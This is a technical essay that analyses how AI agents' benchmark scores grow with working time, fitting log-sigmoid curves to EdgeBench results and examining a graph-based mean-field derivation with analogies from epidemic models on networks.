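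1/45.7 − 1/49.8 = 0.001802

The first difference is 2.087 times the second, so 2^β = 2.087 and β = 1.06. The last term at 8 hours is then 0.001802/(2.087 − 1) = 0.001658. Subtracting it from 1/49.8 gives 1/S_max = 0.018422, so the ceiling is 54.3. The odds at 8 hours are 0.018422/0.001658, or about 11 to 1, so the midpoint is 0.83 hours.

This curve matches the published score of 51.3 at 12 hours and is off by less than 0.3 points at 6 and 10 hours. A least-squares fit to all six scores gives almost the same curve, with a ceiling of 54.9, a midpoint of 0.81 hours and a steepness of 0.99.

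Opus 4.8 reached half its ceiling after about 50 minutes and 72% by the second hour. More than nine tenths of the 12-hour window therefore lies past the midpoint, where the shrinking headroom dominates. The lower half of the S-curve, where self-reinforcement would show most clearly, fits into the first 50 minutes, so the longer runs only add more of the upper half.

A log-Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 55.1 also fits the same three scores, and it stays within 0.1 points of the log-sigmoid from hour 2 to hour 12. Extended back to 15 minutes, however, the log-sigmoid gives 12 points and the log-Gompertz curve gives 6. Frequent scoring in the first hour would therefore distinguish the two laws much better than extending the run by 60 hours, after which they differ by about half a point. Researchers would still have to account for the model's prior knowledge, because an agent's first submission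 can earn a good score before the agent has received any feedback.

The same three-score method gives less stable results for some of the other models.

| Model | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 12 h | Ceiling | Midpoint | Steepness | 12 h on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 0.8 h | 1.06 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.8 | 0.7 h | 0.67 | 48.2 |
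| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 55.3 | 1.5 h | 0.46 | 40.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 | 66.3 | 6.1 h | 0.39 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 34.7 | 0.8 h | 0.80 | 31.1 |

GLM-5.1 has the highest fitted ceiling, although it scored far below Opus 4.8 throughout. Its scores were still climbing steadily, so they give little indication of where they would level off. Lowering its 8-hour score by 0.05 points, which is within rounding error, lowers the ceiling by about 3 points. A different curve, with a ceiling of 48.5, a midpoint of 1.6 hours and a steepness of 0.6, stays within half a point of all six scores. Fits to the full record would be steadier, but a close fit doesn't guarantee a reliable ceiling.

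### Gains without a visible ceiling

Other 2026 studies of agents also found diminishing returns, but described them with different formulas. In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 50 tasks in quantitative finance. In each task, the agent had to turn an economic idea into a factor, a formula for ranking Chinese shares by expected return. It had ten rounds to write code, test it on past data and revise it. The researchers tested each round's factor on data from a later period that the agent never saw.

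Their fit relates the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) to the number of rounds b and the model's general capability C, in standardised units:

Sharpe = 26.383 + 0.430·C − 25.588·b^(−0.020)

With an exponent of 0.020, the formula is nearly a logarithm, and each doubling of the rounds adds about 0.35 to the Sharpe ratio. A plain logarithm had the same error, both on the fitted data and on models left out of the fit. The formula's ceiling for an average model is 26.4, about ten times the best result any model achieved. The data therefore show a slowdown but not a level at which scores stop rising. Unlike a percentage score, the Sharpe ratio has no built-in maximum.

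Scores in this study can also fall, because the agent chooses its best factor using old data and the researchers judge it on new data. DeepSeek-V3.1's combined score for returns and faithfulness to the original idea rose from 13.9 after three rounds to 33.5 after six, then did not improve further.

Deng and colleagues also moved unfinished work between models, which gives more direct evidence on whether progress causes further progress. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 51.1 when it did all ten rounds itself, and 76.4 when it took over from the stronger GLM-5.3 after three. At that point, GLM-5.3's work typically scored about 67 and Qwen3.7-Plus's own about 34. Qwen3.7-Plus therefore gained only about 9 points after taking over GLM-5.3's work, compared with about 17 when it continued its own. The earlier progress carried over, raising the final score by about 25 points, but it did not speed up later progress,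 possibly in part because there was less room left to improve.

Five separate two-round searches also beat one ten-round search by 5 to 6 points for all three models tested. *EdgeBench*'s restart experiment had the opposite result, so the value of a long continuous run seems to depend on the task and on how the agent uses its history.

### A ceiling fixed in advance

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, studied a research agent from Meta that enters machine-learning competitions. Several workers, each with its own GPU, improve a shared collection of solutions. The score is the percentile that the agent would have reached among the human entrants, averaged over 30 competitions. For N workers and t hours, they fitted

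P = 100·g/(g + 1), with g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1)

Here α, β and γ are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the steepness of a log-sigmoid. The fit had an R² of 0.98. The researchers chose the formula because it starts at zero, levels off at 100 and gives diminishing returns to both time and workers. They did not derive it from a model of how the agent makes progress.

The quantity g is the odds, which grow as a power of time under the log-sigmoid law but only logarithmically here. With eight workers, the fitted odds rise from about 1.5 at 3 hours to 3.5 at 72 hours. A log-sigmoid with a steepness of 1 would multiply them by 24 over the same period.

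The two formulas can still fit the same scores if their ceilings differ. With eight workers and Gemini 3.0 as the model, the agent reached the 59.9th percentile at 3 hours, the 71.8th at 24 and the 76.0th at 72. A log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 85 and a steepness of 0.4 passes within 0.1 points of all three. The agent's projected ceiling is therefore 85 or 100, depending on the formula.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also showed that how agents are scored affects the curve. When agents reported their own validation results, the average percentile stalled, at 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed, hidden scoring it kept rising. They attribute the difference mainly to noise, which produced lucky results that sent the search in the wrong direction. Sharing solutions also raised scores. After 72 hours, eight workers that built on earlier solutions reached 76.0, compared with 65.2 for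 eight that always started from scratch.

### Plateaus that end

An agent's score curve can flatten because its own history is holding it back, even when there is still room to improve. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. They tested three set-ups on four optimisation problems: a single agent, four separate agents, and a team of four that could see one another's solutions. Progress slowed in all three as the agents' records grew. On a problem from a programming contest, the agents at first changed around 100 lines of code at a time, but the single agent was soon changing only a few.

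The researchers then continued runs that had stalled on this problem, giving each agent 30 more proposals. Some agents kept their full history, while others started afresh with only the best solution so far.

| Set-up | Gain with full history | Gain with only the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Starting afresh also cost little more than half as much, because the agents no longer had to process long records. With only three repeats per set-up, the sizes of the gains are uncertain (the team's 9.2% has a standard deviation of 6.9), but scores rose in all three. Higher scores were still possible when the agents stalled, so a ceiling fitted to their scores would have been too low.

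This complicates the logistic equation, in which x stands for everything the agent has achieved and always helps. Tan and colleagues separate two things that build up together during a run. The best solution helped later work, but the record of how the agent reached it made the agent more timid. Successive fresh starts on the contest problem brought gains of 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%, so the room for improvement probably shrank too.

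New tools may also end a plateau. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent design an image-recognition network for about ten weeks. It tried roughly 100 ideas one after another. A single early idea produced about 80% of the total gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and dozens of later ideas added very little. Progress resumed after the researchers let the agent search the scientific literature and make larger changes to the code, although the underlying model stayed the same. Because they changed several parts of the set-up at once, in a single run, it isn't clear which change restarted progress.

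## Search as the unlocking of a hidden graph

ByteDance Seed explains the S-curve by modeling a task as a network in which finished parts help the agent finish the rest. The model gives an exact formula for how fast the expected score rises. This formula becomes the logistic equation only when an average replaces the network, and that simplification suits some tasks much better than others.

### Units, weights and influence

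*EdgeBench* represents one task as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node i is a score unit with a weight μ_i, its share of the attainable score, so the weights add up to 1. In a task with 200 equal tests, every μ_i is 1/200. The variable n_i is 1 if the agent has unlocked unit i (passed the test or proved the lemma) and 0 if it has not. The normalized score is the total weight of the unlocked units:

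x = Σ_i μ_i·n_i

An arrow from unit j to unit i has a strength K_ij, which is zero or positive and measures how much having j helps the agent get i. These strengths form the influence matrix K, which depends on the model as well as the task, because one model may reuse a working parser for ten other jobs while another never reuses it. The graph leaves out units that the model cannot reach, so x = 1 corresponds to the fitted ceiling. Nobody observes K, and the derivation assumes that it exists and works out what would follow.

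Two rules govern how the graph changes. Unlocking is permanent, and a locked unit's hazard is proportional to the total influence it receives from unlocked units:

hazard of unit i = η·h_i, where h_i = Σ_j K_ij·n_j

The constant η converts influence into a chance per unit of the clock τ, which is the logarithm of working time. *EdgeBench* justifies this choice of clock with a separate argument.

Both rules are simplifications. A best-so-far score cannot fall, but the set of units behind it can change, as when a rewrite passes five new tests and breaks two old ones. Because influences add up, a single unlocked neighbour is enough to give a locked unit some chance of unlocking, so the formula cannot represent a unit that needs two others at once.

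### The frontier cut

Suppose a small program has four scored parts: a parser worth 0.4 of the score, a database worth 0.3, a search function worth 0.2 and an export function worth 0.1. The parser helps the search function with strength 2, and it helps the database and the export function with strength 1 each. The database helps the search function with strength 1 and the export function with strength 3. Let η be 0.1.

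An agent that has the parser and the database has x = 0.7. Search receives an influence of 3 and export receives 4, so their hazards are 0.3 and 0.4. The expected growth rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.10 per unit of the clock.

The same calculation works for any graph:

1. In a very short time Δτ, a locked unit i unlocks with a probability of about η·h_i·Δτ.
2. Unlocking it adds μ_i to the score, so its expected contribution is μ_i·η·h_i·Δτ.
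3. The chance that two units unlock within the same Δτ is proportional to Δτ², so it becomes negligible as Δτ shrinks.
4. Adding up the contributions of all locked units and dividing by Δτ gives the expected growth rate.

Writing out h_i, the result is

expected growth rate = η·C, where C = Σ_(i locked) Σ_(j unlocked) μ_i·K_ij

The double sum C is the frontier cut. It includes only the arrows that run from unlocked units to locked ones, each weighted by the score it could add.

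Given the two rules, this identity is exact for every matrix K and every state of the task, but it doesn't contain x(1 − x). Suppose the agent has the parser, search and export, but not the database. Its score is again 0.7, but now only the arrow from the parser to the database crosses the frontier, so the cut is 0.3 and the expected growth rate is 0.03, less than a third of the earlier figure. The same score can therefore give different growth rates, whereas the logistic equation requires the score alone to determine the rate.

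### Where the logistic equation enters

The mean-field step assumes that the cut depends only on the total weight on each side:

C ≈ κ·x(1 − x)

Putting this into the identity gives dx/dτ = β·x(1 − x), with β = η·κ. The constant κ is the influence that an average unit would receive if all the others were unlocked. Only the product of η and κ appears in the curve, so a fitted steepness cannot distinguish a densely connected task from an agent that makes good use of a few connections.

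For equal units, the approximation holds on any graph, even a simple chain, when averaged over random choices of which units are unlocked. If k of the N units are chosen at random to be unlocked, every arrow has the same chance, k(N − k)/(N(N − 1)), of running from an unlocked unit to a locked one. The average cut is therefore proportional to x(1 − x).

Ward, Timár and Simon (2025) derive mean-field equations by this kind of averaging in *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks*. They group all states that have the same number of nodes in each condition, and give each group the average of its members' rates. This average can be wrong because the states that occur may not be typical of their group. Unlocking spreads along arrows, so unlocked units tend to cluster, and a cluster usually has fewer arrows leading out of it than the same number of scattered units. Ward and colleagues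 note that real networks routinely violate the assumptions behind mean-field equations, and that the size of the resulting error is hard to predict.

### Cut mixing and small units

The limit theorem in *EdgeBench* considers larger and larger tasks, with N score units, and needs two conditions.

Cut mixing concerns the drift, or expected growth rate. Let ε be the largest difference, over all pairs of sets of units A and B, between the influence that runs from B to A and the product κ·μ(A)·μ(B), where μ(A) is the total weight of A. Cut mixing requires ε to approach zero as N grows. The drift is then within η·ε of β·x(1 − x), whichever units the agent has unlocked.

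This condition is weaker than requiring equal influence between all pairs. Suppose a task has 200 units, and a coin toss for every ordered pair decides whether the influence is 2κ/200 or zero. No entry of K is close to the average of κ/200. But if the agent has unlocked 100 units, 10,000 possible arrows cross the frontier. About 5,000 of them exist, give or take 50, so the cut is typically within about 1% of its mean-field value. The error is larger for a frontier chosen to be as unrepresentative as possible, but that error also shrinks as the graph grows. *Local-density dependent Markov processes on graphons with epidemiological applications* (Keliger, Horváth and Takács, 2020) describes the same contrast for random graphs, which approach a constant when one compares whole sets of nodes but not individual pairs.

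Cut mixing is also not necessary for a logistic curve. For example, half the units in a task might be program features and half diagnostic tools. If every feature helps every tool and vice versa, but units of the same kind do not help each other, cut mixing does not hold. Any difference between the two halves' progress still shrinks exponentially, and once they are level the score follows the logistic equation.

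The condition that units be small removes the jumps. Let q be the sum of the squared weights, Σ μ_i², which is 1/N for N equal units. The theorem requires both q and H·q to approach zero, where H is the most influence any unit can receive. If one hidden test carries half the score, the curve will jump by half its height when the agent passes that test, even if the expected growth is well behaved.

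*EdgeBench* closely follows one such uneven run, in which GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal. The judge scored five components with weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. If each component were a single unit, q would be 0.215, which is coarser than five equal units. The components earn partial credit, but the run still moved in jumps. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the component with the largest weight rose from 64 to 89, which accounts for the whole rise in the total score from 52.3 to 59.7.

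Even many small tests can behave like a few large ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent recentred its analysis on the moment the two black holes merged, which improved one waveform and both spectrograms together. The model assumes that units unlock one at a time and independently. If a single insight makes forty tests pass at once, they act as one large unit, and the curve should be less smooth than it would be with forty independent tests.

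The proof of the theorem splits the score at any moment into four parts: the starting value, the growth that the logistic equation predicts, an error from imperfect mixing, and luck.

- Over an interval of length T, the mixing error adds up to at most η·ε·T.
- Luck is the running difference between actual and expected gains. Unlocking unit i contributes a squared jump of μ_i², so the variance grows no faster than η·H·q per unit of the clock. An inequality due to the mathematician Joseph Doob then bounds the largest deviation at any point in the interval, whose mean square is at most 4·η·H·q·T.
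- Errors can compound, because an agent that gets ahead by luck also grows faster. Another standard result, Gronwall's inequality, limits this compounding to a factor of e^(βT).

As N grows, both kinds of error vanish and the score converges to the logistic curve.

The guarantee is weak for tasks of realistic size. For 200 equal tests on a complete graph with β = 1, a run followed from 15 minutes to 12 hours has T = ln 48 ≈ 3.9. The bound on random variation is then about 0.28 of the ceiling, and compounding could multiply it by 48. Real runs would vary much less than this, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

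The theorem also requires a positive starting share. A single unit out of N is not enough, because its share tends to zero as N grows. The theorem therefore describes how progress spreads once the agent has a positive share, and it doesn't explain how the agent reaches that share.

### The cut on particular graphs

The table shows how the expected growth rate depends on the graph when all units have equal weight, leaving out constants.

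| Graph | Growth rate | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | x(1 − x) | Logistic |
| One hub that helps all the others | 1 − x | Steepest at the start, then flattening |
| Chain | Constant | Straight line until the task is finished |
| Square grid, starting in the middle | About √x until growth reaches the edges | Speeds up quadratically, then slows |
| Two weakly linked modules | Depends on each module's progress | Two successive rises |
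| Each unit needs m others at once | About x^m·(1 − x) | Long slow start, then a late rise |

On a complete graph, every unit helps every other with strength κ/N. If k units are unlocked, k(N − k) arrows cross the frontier. Each contributes κ/N² to the cut, so with x = k/N the cut is exactly κ·x(1 − x) for every N, although when each unit unlocks is still random.

In *EdgeBench*, ByteDance Seed argues that in a software task "a runnable baseline makes later debugging meaningful". Taken literally, this example gives the hub, where the baseline is the only unit that helps the others. Every other unit's hazard is then constant once the agent has the baseline, and the score flattens from that point on, as in independent guessing. Strong dependence on earlier work therefore produces an S-curve only if later units also help the units after them.

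In a chain, each unit helps only the next one, so only one arrow crosses the frontier at a time and the score rises at a constant rate. With a logarithmic clock, this gives the log-linear formula, which fitted the benchmark averages much worse than the S-curves. Long unfinished chains therefore cannot dominate the benchmark, but shorter chains that end at different times could still be common.

A square grid is better connected, but growth there still depends on the boundary. Take 100 rows of 100 units, each helping its immediate neighbours. A 10-by-10 block in the middle has x = 0.01 and 40 links across its edge, while a 50-by-50 block has x = 0.25 and 200 links. The larger block therefore grows five times as fast, whereas under logistic growth it would grow 19 times as fast. Probabilists study this process as the Richardson model. According to *The pleasures and pains of studying the two-type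 Richardson model* (2015), the infected region grows linearly over time in every direction and settles into a fixed shape, so its area grows with the square of time.

Grids with the same score can also have very different numbers of links across the frontier. At x = 0.5, only 100 links cross it if the left half of the grid is unlocked, but all 19,800 do if the unlocked units form a checkerboard. A random scatter gives about 9,900, the value the mean-field approximation uses.

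For two modules, A and B, one equation is no longer enough. Suppose each is well mixed inside, and the influence between them is weaker by a factor δ. With β = 1,

dx_A/dτ = (1 − x_A)(x_A + δ·x_B)

dx_B/dτ = (1 − x_B)(x_B + δ·x_A)

The table shows the solution for δ = 0.0001, with 1% of A unlocked at the start and nothing in B.

| Clock reading | Module A | Module B | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
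| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 36% | 0% | 18% |
| 6 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | 97% | 1% | 49% |
| 10 | 100% | 9% | 54% |
| 12 | 100% | 43% | 72% |
| 14 | 100% | 85% | 92% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Someone who fitted a logistic curve at reading 8 would put the ceiling near 50% and miss half the task. Small tasks would also be less predictable than the table suggests. With 1,000 units in each module, the first breakthrough in B would come an average of about 10 clock units after A was finished, so the start of the second rise would vary widely between runs. Ward and colleagues' method produces equations of this kind for any division of the network into groups. With a single group it gives the ordinary mean-field equation, and with one group per node it recovers the exact process.

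If a unit needs m others at once, and each is unlocked with probability x, the chance that all m are unlocked is x^m. This gives a growth rate of about x^m·(1 − x), which peaks at x = m/(m + 1). Raising m mainly slows early growth. With all constants set to 1, logistic growth (m = 1) takes 2.9 time units to go from 5% to 50%, while m = 2 takes 21 and m = 3 takes 219. Going from 50% to 95% slows much less, taking 2.9, 3.9 and 5.3 time units for m = 1, 2 and 3.

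This formula assumes that each attempt uses a new random set of m units. The result can be very different if the requirements are fixed. Suppose every unit requires two particular others, chosen at random in advance, and 5% of the units start unlocked. The share y that eventually unlocks satisfies y = 0.05 + 0.95·y², since a unit must either start unlocked or have both its requirements met. Unlocking stops at the smaller solution, 5.3%. The remaining units stay locked because they belong to loops of units that require one another, or depend on units in those loops. A task that somebody can finish has no such loops. Its requirements form layers, and the speed of unlocking depends on how many units each layer makes available.

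Economists face a similar problem when they model production that needs several inputs at once. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) multiplies together one factor for each capability an activity requires, so in the strict version one missing capability reduces output to zero. The looser version allows a small "cold-start" output without it. Activities also share capabilities, so investment in one makes related ones easier. A task can likewise combine strict requirements within a unit with looser help between units, and *EdgeBench*'s additive hazard cannot represent this combination.

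### What epidemics show about the average

Keliger and colleagues prove that an epidemic on a large random network converges to its mean-field equations if the average number of contacts grows faster than the logarithm of the population. They also prove that convergence can fail if the average stays fixed. Their counterexample is a disease that people can catch again after recovering. On a random network with an average of two contacts, about 14% of people have none. If those people are the first to be infected, they recover without infecting anyone, while the mean-field equation predicts further infections. Similarly, an agent could collect its first points from units that don't help it with anything else, such as a correctly formatted file.

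Having few contacts is not necessarily a serious problem, however. Miller, Slim and Volz (2011), in *Edge-Based Compartmental Modeling for Infectious Disease Spread Part I*, derive equations for large random networks in which everyone keeps the same contacts. If each person has d contacts and nobody recovers, their equations reduce to

dx/dτ = b·d·(1 − x)·(1 − (1 − x)^(1 − 2/d))

where b is the rate of transmission per contact. This is the Richards equation with the missing share in place of the achieved one, and as d grows it approaches the logistic.

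| Contacts per person | Early growth compared with mean-field | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Very many | 100% | 0.50 |

Early growth is slower because each transmission uses up one link and opens only d − 1 new ones, a net gain of d − 2. The shape of the curve changes very little, however. If the links are random, even a task whose units each have only five neighbours would produce a nearly logistic curve, though a less steep one than the mean-field formula gives. *Edge-based compartmental modeling for epidemic spread Part II* (2011) proves that the network equations approach the ordinary mean-field model as the number of contacts increases.

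Miller and colleagues also simulated a disease from which people recover on four networks of 500,000 people with an average of five contacts each. Their equations matched the simulations, while the mean-field model based on the average number of contacts did not. When contacts were distributed more unequally, the epidemic peaked earlier and generally reached fewer people.

Real networks are less random. *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks* (Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues, 2010) compares mean-field predictions with simulations on 21 real networks. One test modelled a disease that people can catch repeatedly and measured the error in the predicted long-run share of people infected.

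| Network | Mean contacts | Mean contacts of a node's neighbours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users at Oklahoma | 102 | 186 | 1% |
| Internet providers' networks | 4.0 | 474 | 3% |
| Users of PGP encryption | 4.6 | 13 | 16% |
| Electronic circuit | 3.2 | 4.0 | 23% |
| Power grid, western United States | 2.7 | 4.0 | 29% |

The internet network has few contacts per node, but the approximation works well because most nodes connect to large hubs. Gleeson and colleagues explain that a neighbour with many other contacts depends little on any one node, so treating the two as independent causes only a small error. The error grows when poorly connected nodes link mainly to one another, and it reached almost 90% in an artificial network where every node has three contacts and belongs to a triangle.

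These percentages do not carry over directly to agents, because score units in the model never relock. Every unit the agent can reach eventually unlocks, so a failure of mixing changes when the score rises but not its final value. Still, the two worst real networks are engineered systems with mostly local connections, which is not encouraging for large software projects.

A debate about COVID-19 shows why recovery matters in such comparisons. *A network-based explanation of why most COVID-19 infection curves are linear* (Thurner, Klimek and Hanel, 2020) simulated 1,000 people in a network of mostly local contacts with a few long-distance links. When each person had eight contacts, infections followed an S-curve. With three, they rose almost in a straight line and stopped at about 17% of the population, whereas the mean-field model predicted 77%. *Infection curves on small-world networks...*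 (Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi, 2021) objected that such straight lines appear only close to the threshold between spreading and dying out. Thurner and colleagues' *Reply to Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi* (2021) said they had never claimed otherwise. Without recovery there is no such threshold, so this result gives no reason to expect straight lines from agents, although the chain and the grid do because their links are purely local.

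### Software, proofs and research

For software, a hub followed by modules seems more natural than a complete graph. A compiler has to read a program before it can do anything else with it, but after that, progress on one module, such as faster arithmetic, may not help with another, such as error messages. *EdgeBench* describes its software tasks as code bases of interdependent modules, where an agent must account for effects across modules. On the compiler task described earlier, Opus 4.8 gained nearly all its points in the first two hours. A hub would produce this pattern, but so would a model that started with most of the answer.

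The proof checker Lean accepts a formal proof only if everything it uses is available. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) maps these dependencies for Lean's main mathematical library, linking each theorem and definition to its premises, the named items that appear in its fully written-out proof. The resulting network looks like the graph in which each unit needs several others at once. But an agent's task is easier than the formula x^m·(1 − x) implies, because the agent starts with whatever the library already contains, many theorems have more than one proof, and Lean inserts some technical premises automatically.

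A map of premises records what the finished proof uses, whereas the influence matrix K describes what helps the agent find it. A solved lemma may suggest a method for proving a similar one without appearing in its proof, and a premise may be so obvious that having it doesn't speed up the search. Knowing every dependency in a project is therefore not enough to determine K. GPT-5.5's late jump on Fermat's Last Theorem is consistent with a bottleneck between two parts of a proof, but a single curve is not enough to establish that there was one.

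In the gravitational-wave run, solving one part of the task seems to have helped with some parts more than others. The agent first needed a pipeline that produced scoreable output, and *EdgeBench* argues that this made the later repairs possible. But after 12 hours, the agent had scored 89 on the motion of the black holes and in the low forties on both spectrograms. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. This looks like a graph with an early hub and loosely connected parts after it, although one run on one task is weak evidence.

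### What ByteDance Seed claims for the derivation

*EdgeBench* lists most of these difficulties. Large score units produce plateaus and jumps in the curve. Bottlenecks, modules and chains of prerequisites can delay the take-off, add further inflections or turn the curve into a sum of several S-curves. The ceiling can also move if a long run makes connections usable that were out of reach in a short one, and x then no longer measures progress towards a fixed total. The tasks being averaged may have different midpoints and speeds, and the measure of time may be wrong for environments that change on their own schedule, such as those with daily data updates.

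ByteDance Seed therefore presents the derivation as "a sufficient mechanism", meaning that the log-sigmoid law follows if the conditions hold. The law can also arise when they don't, so a good fit is not evidence that tasks are well mixed. For example, the task made of features and tools violates cut mixing and still ends up on a logistic curve. A random graph with five links per unit has its inflection at 0.54, and *EdgeBench*'s averages could hardly distinguish the log-sigmoid from curves with inflections at 0.37 and 0.63.

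## Why the curve runs in the logarithm of time

The frontier equation leads to the log-sigmoid law only because *EdgeBench* defines its hazards per unit of log time. A logistic curve in ordinary hours would not fit the data. If it passes through Opus 4.8's average scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours, its ceiling is 50.4, which is below the 50.9 the model had already reached by hour 10. *EdgeBench* proposes that the curve stretches out because each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching.

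### A search that keeps multiplying

In this argument, every link in the influence graph has a difficulty r, which is how far the agent must search before it can use the link. Each level of difficulty contains b times as many links as the one before. If b = 2 and the first level takes an hour to search, the next three take 2, 4 and 8 hours. The agent therefore finishes the first level after 1 hour, the second after 3, the third after 7 and the fourth after 15.

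In continuous form, the effort per unit of difficulty is V₀·e^(hr), where V₀ is the effort at the easy end and h = ln b if levels are one unit apart. Searching everything up to difficulty r therefore takes

(V₀/h)·(e^(hr) − 1)

An agent that supplies ν units of effort per hour has supplied νt after t hours. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives

r(t) = (1/h)·ln(1 + hνt/V₀)

Now suppose that the score grows logistically in the difficulty reached, so that dx/dr = γ·x(1 − x). Once t is much larger than V₀/(hν), each unit of log time adds 1/h to r, and

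dx/d(ln t) = β·x(1 − x), with β = γ/h

The steepness can therefore be low because the agent makes poor use of what it has unlocked (small γ) or because the task's search space grows quickly (large h). For example, raising b from 2 to 4 halves β. At β = 1, close to the estimate for Opus 4.8, the odds double whenever the total search effort doubles, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that value.

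The "1 +" inside the logarithm matters early in a run. With it, the score starts from what the agent can achieve immediately, whereas the fitted law starts from zero. A positive start is more realistic, because models' first attempts averaged about 6.9 points on the 18 tasks that *EdgeBench* uses to compare learning speeds. Dropping the term is reasonable only if V₀/(hν) is much shorter than the midpoint, so for Opus 4.8 it would have to be a matter of minutes.

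The logarithm remains under some changes to these assumptions. If the agent searches faster over time, so that its total effort grows as t², r still rises with ln t and β doubles. But if the structure grows only as the square of the difficulty, r rises as the cube root of time, and the log-sigmoid law no longer follows.

Psychologists have combined exponentials in a similar way. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews a 1981 model by Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom in which people learn a skill by joining small steps into larger chunks. Larger chunks save more time, but the number of situations they must cover grows exponentially with their size. As a result, the time needed for the task falls as a power of the amount of practice.

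### The law in hours

Since ln t rises by 1/t per hour, the same law in ordinary hours is

dx/dt = (β/t)·x(1 − x)

The hazard of each missing unit is β·x/t per hour, so each unlocked unit's hourly help falls as 1/t. If at hour 2 a working parser adds 10% per hour to the chance of passing some test, at hour 20 it adds only 1% per hour. According to the search argument, the parser still gives the same help per level of difficulty, but each level takes ten times as long at hour 20 as at hour 2.

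Meanwhile x is growing, which works in the opposite direction. Differentiating the logarithm of the hourly rate shows which effect is stronger:

d/dt ln(dx/dt) = (β(1 − 2x) − 1)/t

For β ≤ 1, the curve is concave from the start, so progress per hour never increases, even though the growth model is self-reinforcing. For β > 1, progress per hour increases until x = (β − 1)/(2β). With the hand-fitted β of 1.06 for Opus 4.8, this happens at 3% of the ceiling, after about two minutes. The hand-fitted values for the other four AI models are all below 1. A lack of acceleration in the benchmark averages is therefore not evidence against self-reinforcement.

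The odds grow as t^β. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the time increases by a factor of 81^(1/β). The table gives the times for a midpoint of 4 hours.

| β | 10% of ceiling | 90% | 99% | Time to 90% ÷ time to 10% | Fastest hourly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 minutes | 13.5 days | 4.5 years | 6,561 | At the start |
| 1 | 27 minutes | 36 hours | 16.5 days | 81 | At the start |
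| 2 | 80 minutes | 12 hours | 40 hours | 9 | After 2.3 hours, at 25% |

The curve is approximately a power law at both ends. Well before the midpoint, x is about (t/t_mid)^β. Well after it, the headroom is about (t_mid/t)^β, so doubling the time removes 29% of the remaining headroom for β = 0.5, half for β = 1 and three quarters for β = 2. If the curve were logistic in time rather than in its logarithm, the headroom would eventually shrink by the same share every hour, which is much faster than a power law.

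Late in a run, x is close to 1, and the hazard is close to β/t regardless of what the agent has unlocked. Any other process whose hazard falls as β/t has the same upper tail, which is another reason long runs provide little evidence about self-reinforcement.

### Constant influence in a growing graph

The weakest step in the search argument is the assumption that γ doesn't change with difficulty. *EdgeBench* assumes this, calling the coefficient "scale-stationary", but does not derive it. As r rises, the agent can use more links, and *EdgeBench* keeps the earlier ones active too, so the influence crossing the frontier should grow.

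The result depends heavily on how strong the harder links are. If all links are equally strong, the usable influence grows roughly as e^(hr), but the time needed per unit of difficulty also grows as e^(hr). The two cancel, so the curve soon becomes logistic in ordinary hours, which does not fit.

| Strength of the links at each harder level | Total usable influence | Log-odds eventually rise in proportion to |
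|---|---|---|
| The same | Grows as t | t |
| b times weaker | Grows as ln t | (ln t)² |
| More than b times weaker | Approaches a constant | ln t |

Only the last row gives the log-sigmoid law. In that case, most of the influence comes from easy links that the agent found early, and it isn't obvious why they should help less per hour while the agent searches elsewhere. This problem disappears if each link can help only once, when the agent first reaches it. Every level must then contain the same total influence, spread over b times as many links as the level before.

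A related problem is that the number of score units limits the number of links between them. A task with 200 units has at most 39,800 ordered pairs, and only 1,000 links if each unit is helped by five others. Search effort grows 288-fold between 15 minutes and 72 hours. If the number of links found grew in proportion, an agent that had found all 1,000 by 72 hours would have none left to find after that, and would have found only three or four by 15 minutes.

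The growing structure more plausibly consists mostly of dead ends. If a proof offers ten plausible moves at each step, there are 10 one-step attempts, 100 two-step attempts and 1,000 three-step attempts, and only a few of them may lead toward a proof. This interpretation fits *EdgeBench*, which uses the number of links as a proxy for search volume. It requires useful moves to become rarer at exactly the rate that candidates multiply.

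The logarithm of elapsed time may not be the best clock for every environment. If a judge takes two hours to return its first result, the agent has no official feedback until then, and ln(t − 2) may work better than ln t. A hard deadline may prompt a burst of work at the end. For such cases, *EdgeBench* suggests a different clock, or one that changes between stages.

Choosing the zero point can be difficult even without a schedule. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (Sibani, Boettcher and Jensen, 2020) describes a palaeontological study that fitted a logarithmic curve to the running total of extinct marine families in the fossil record. To get a straight line, the study had to measure time from 262 million years before the Cambrian period, when the record begins.

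### Ever rarer improvements

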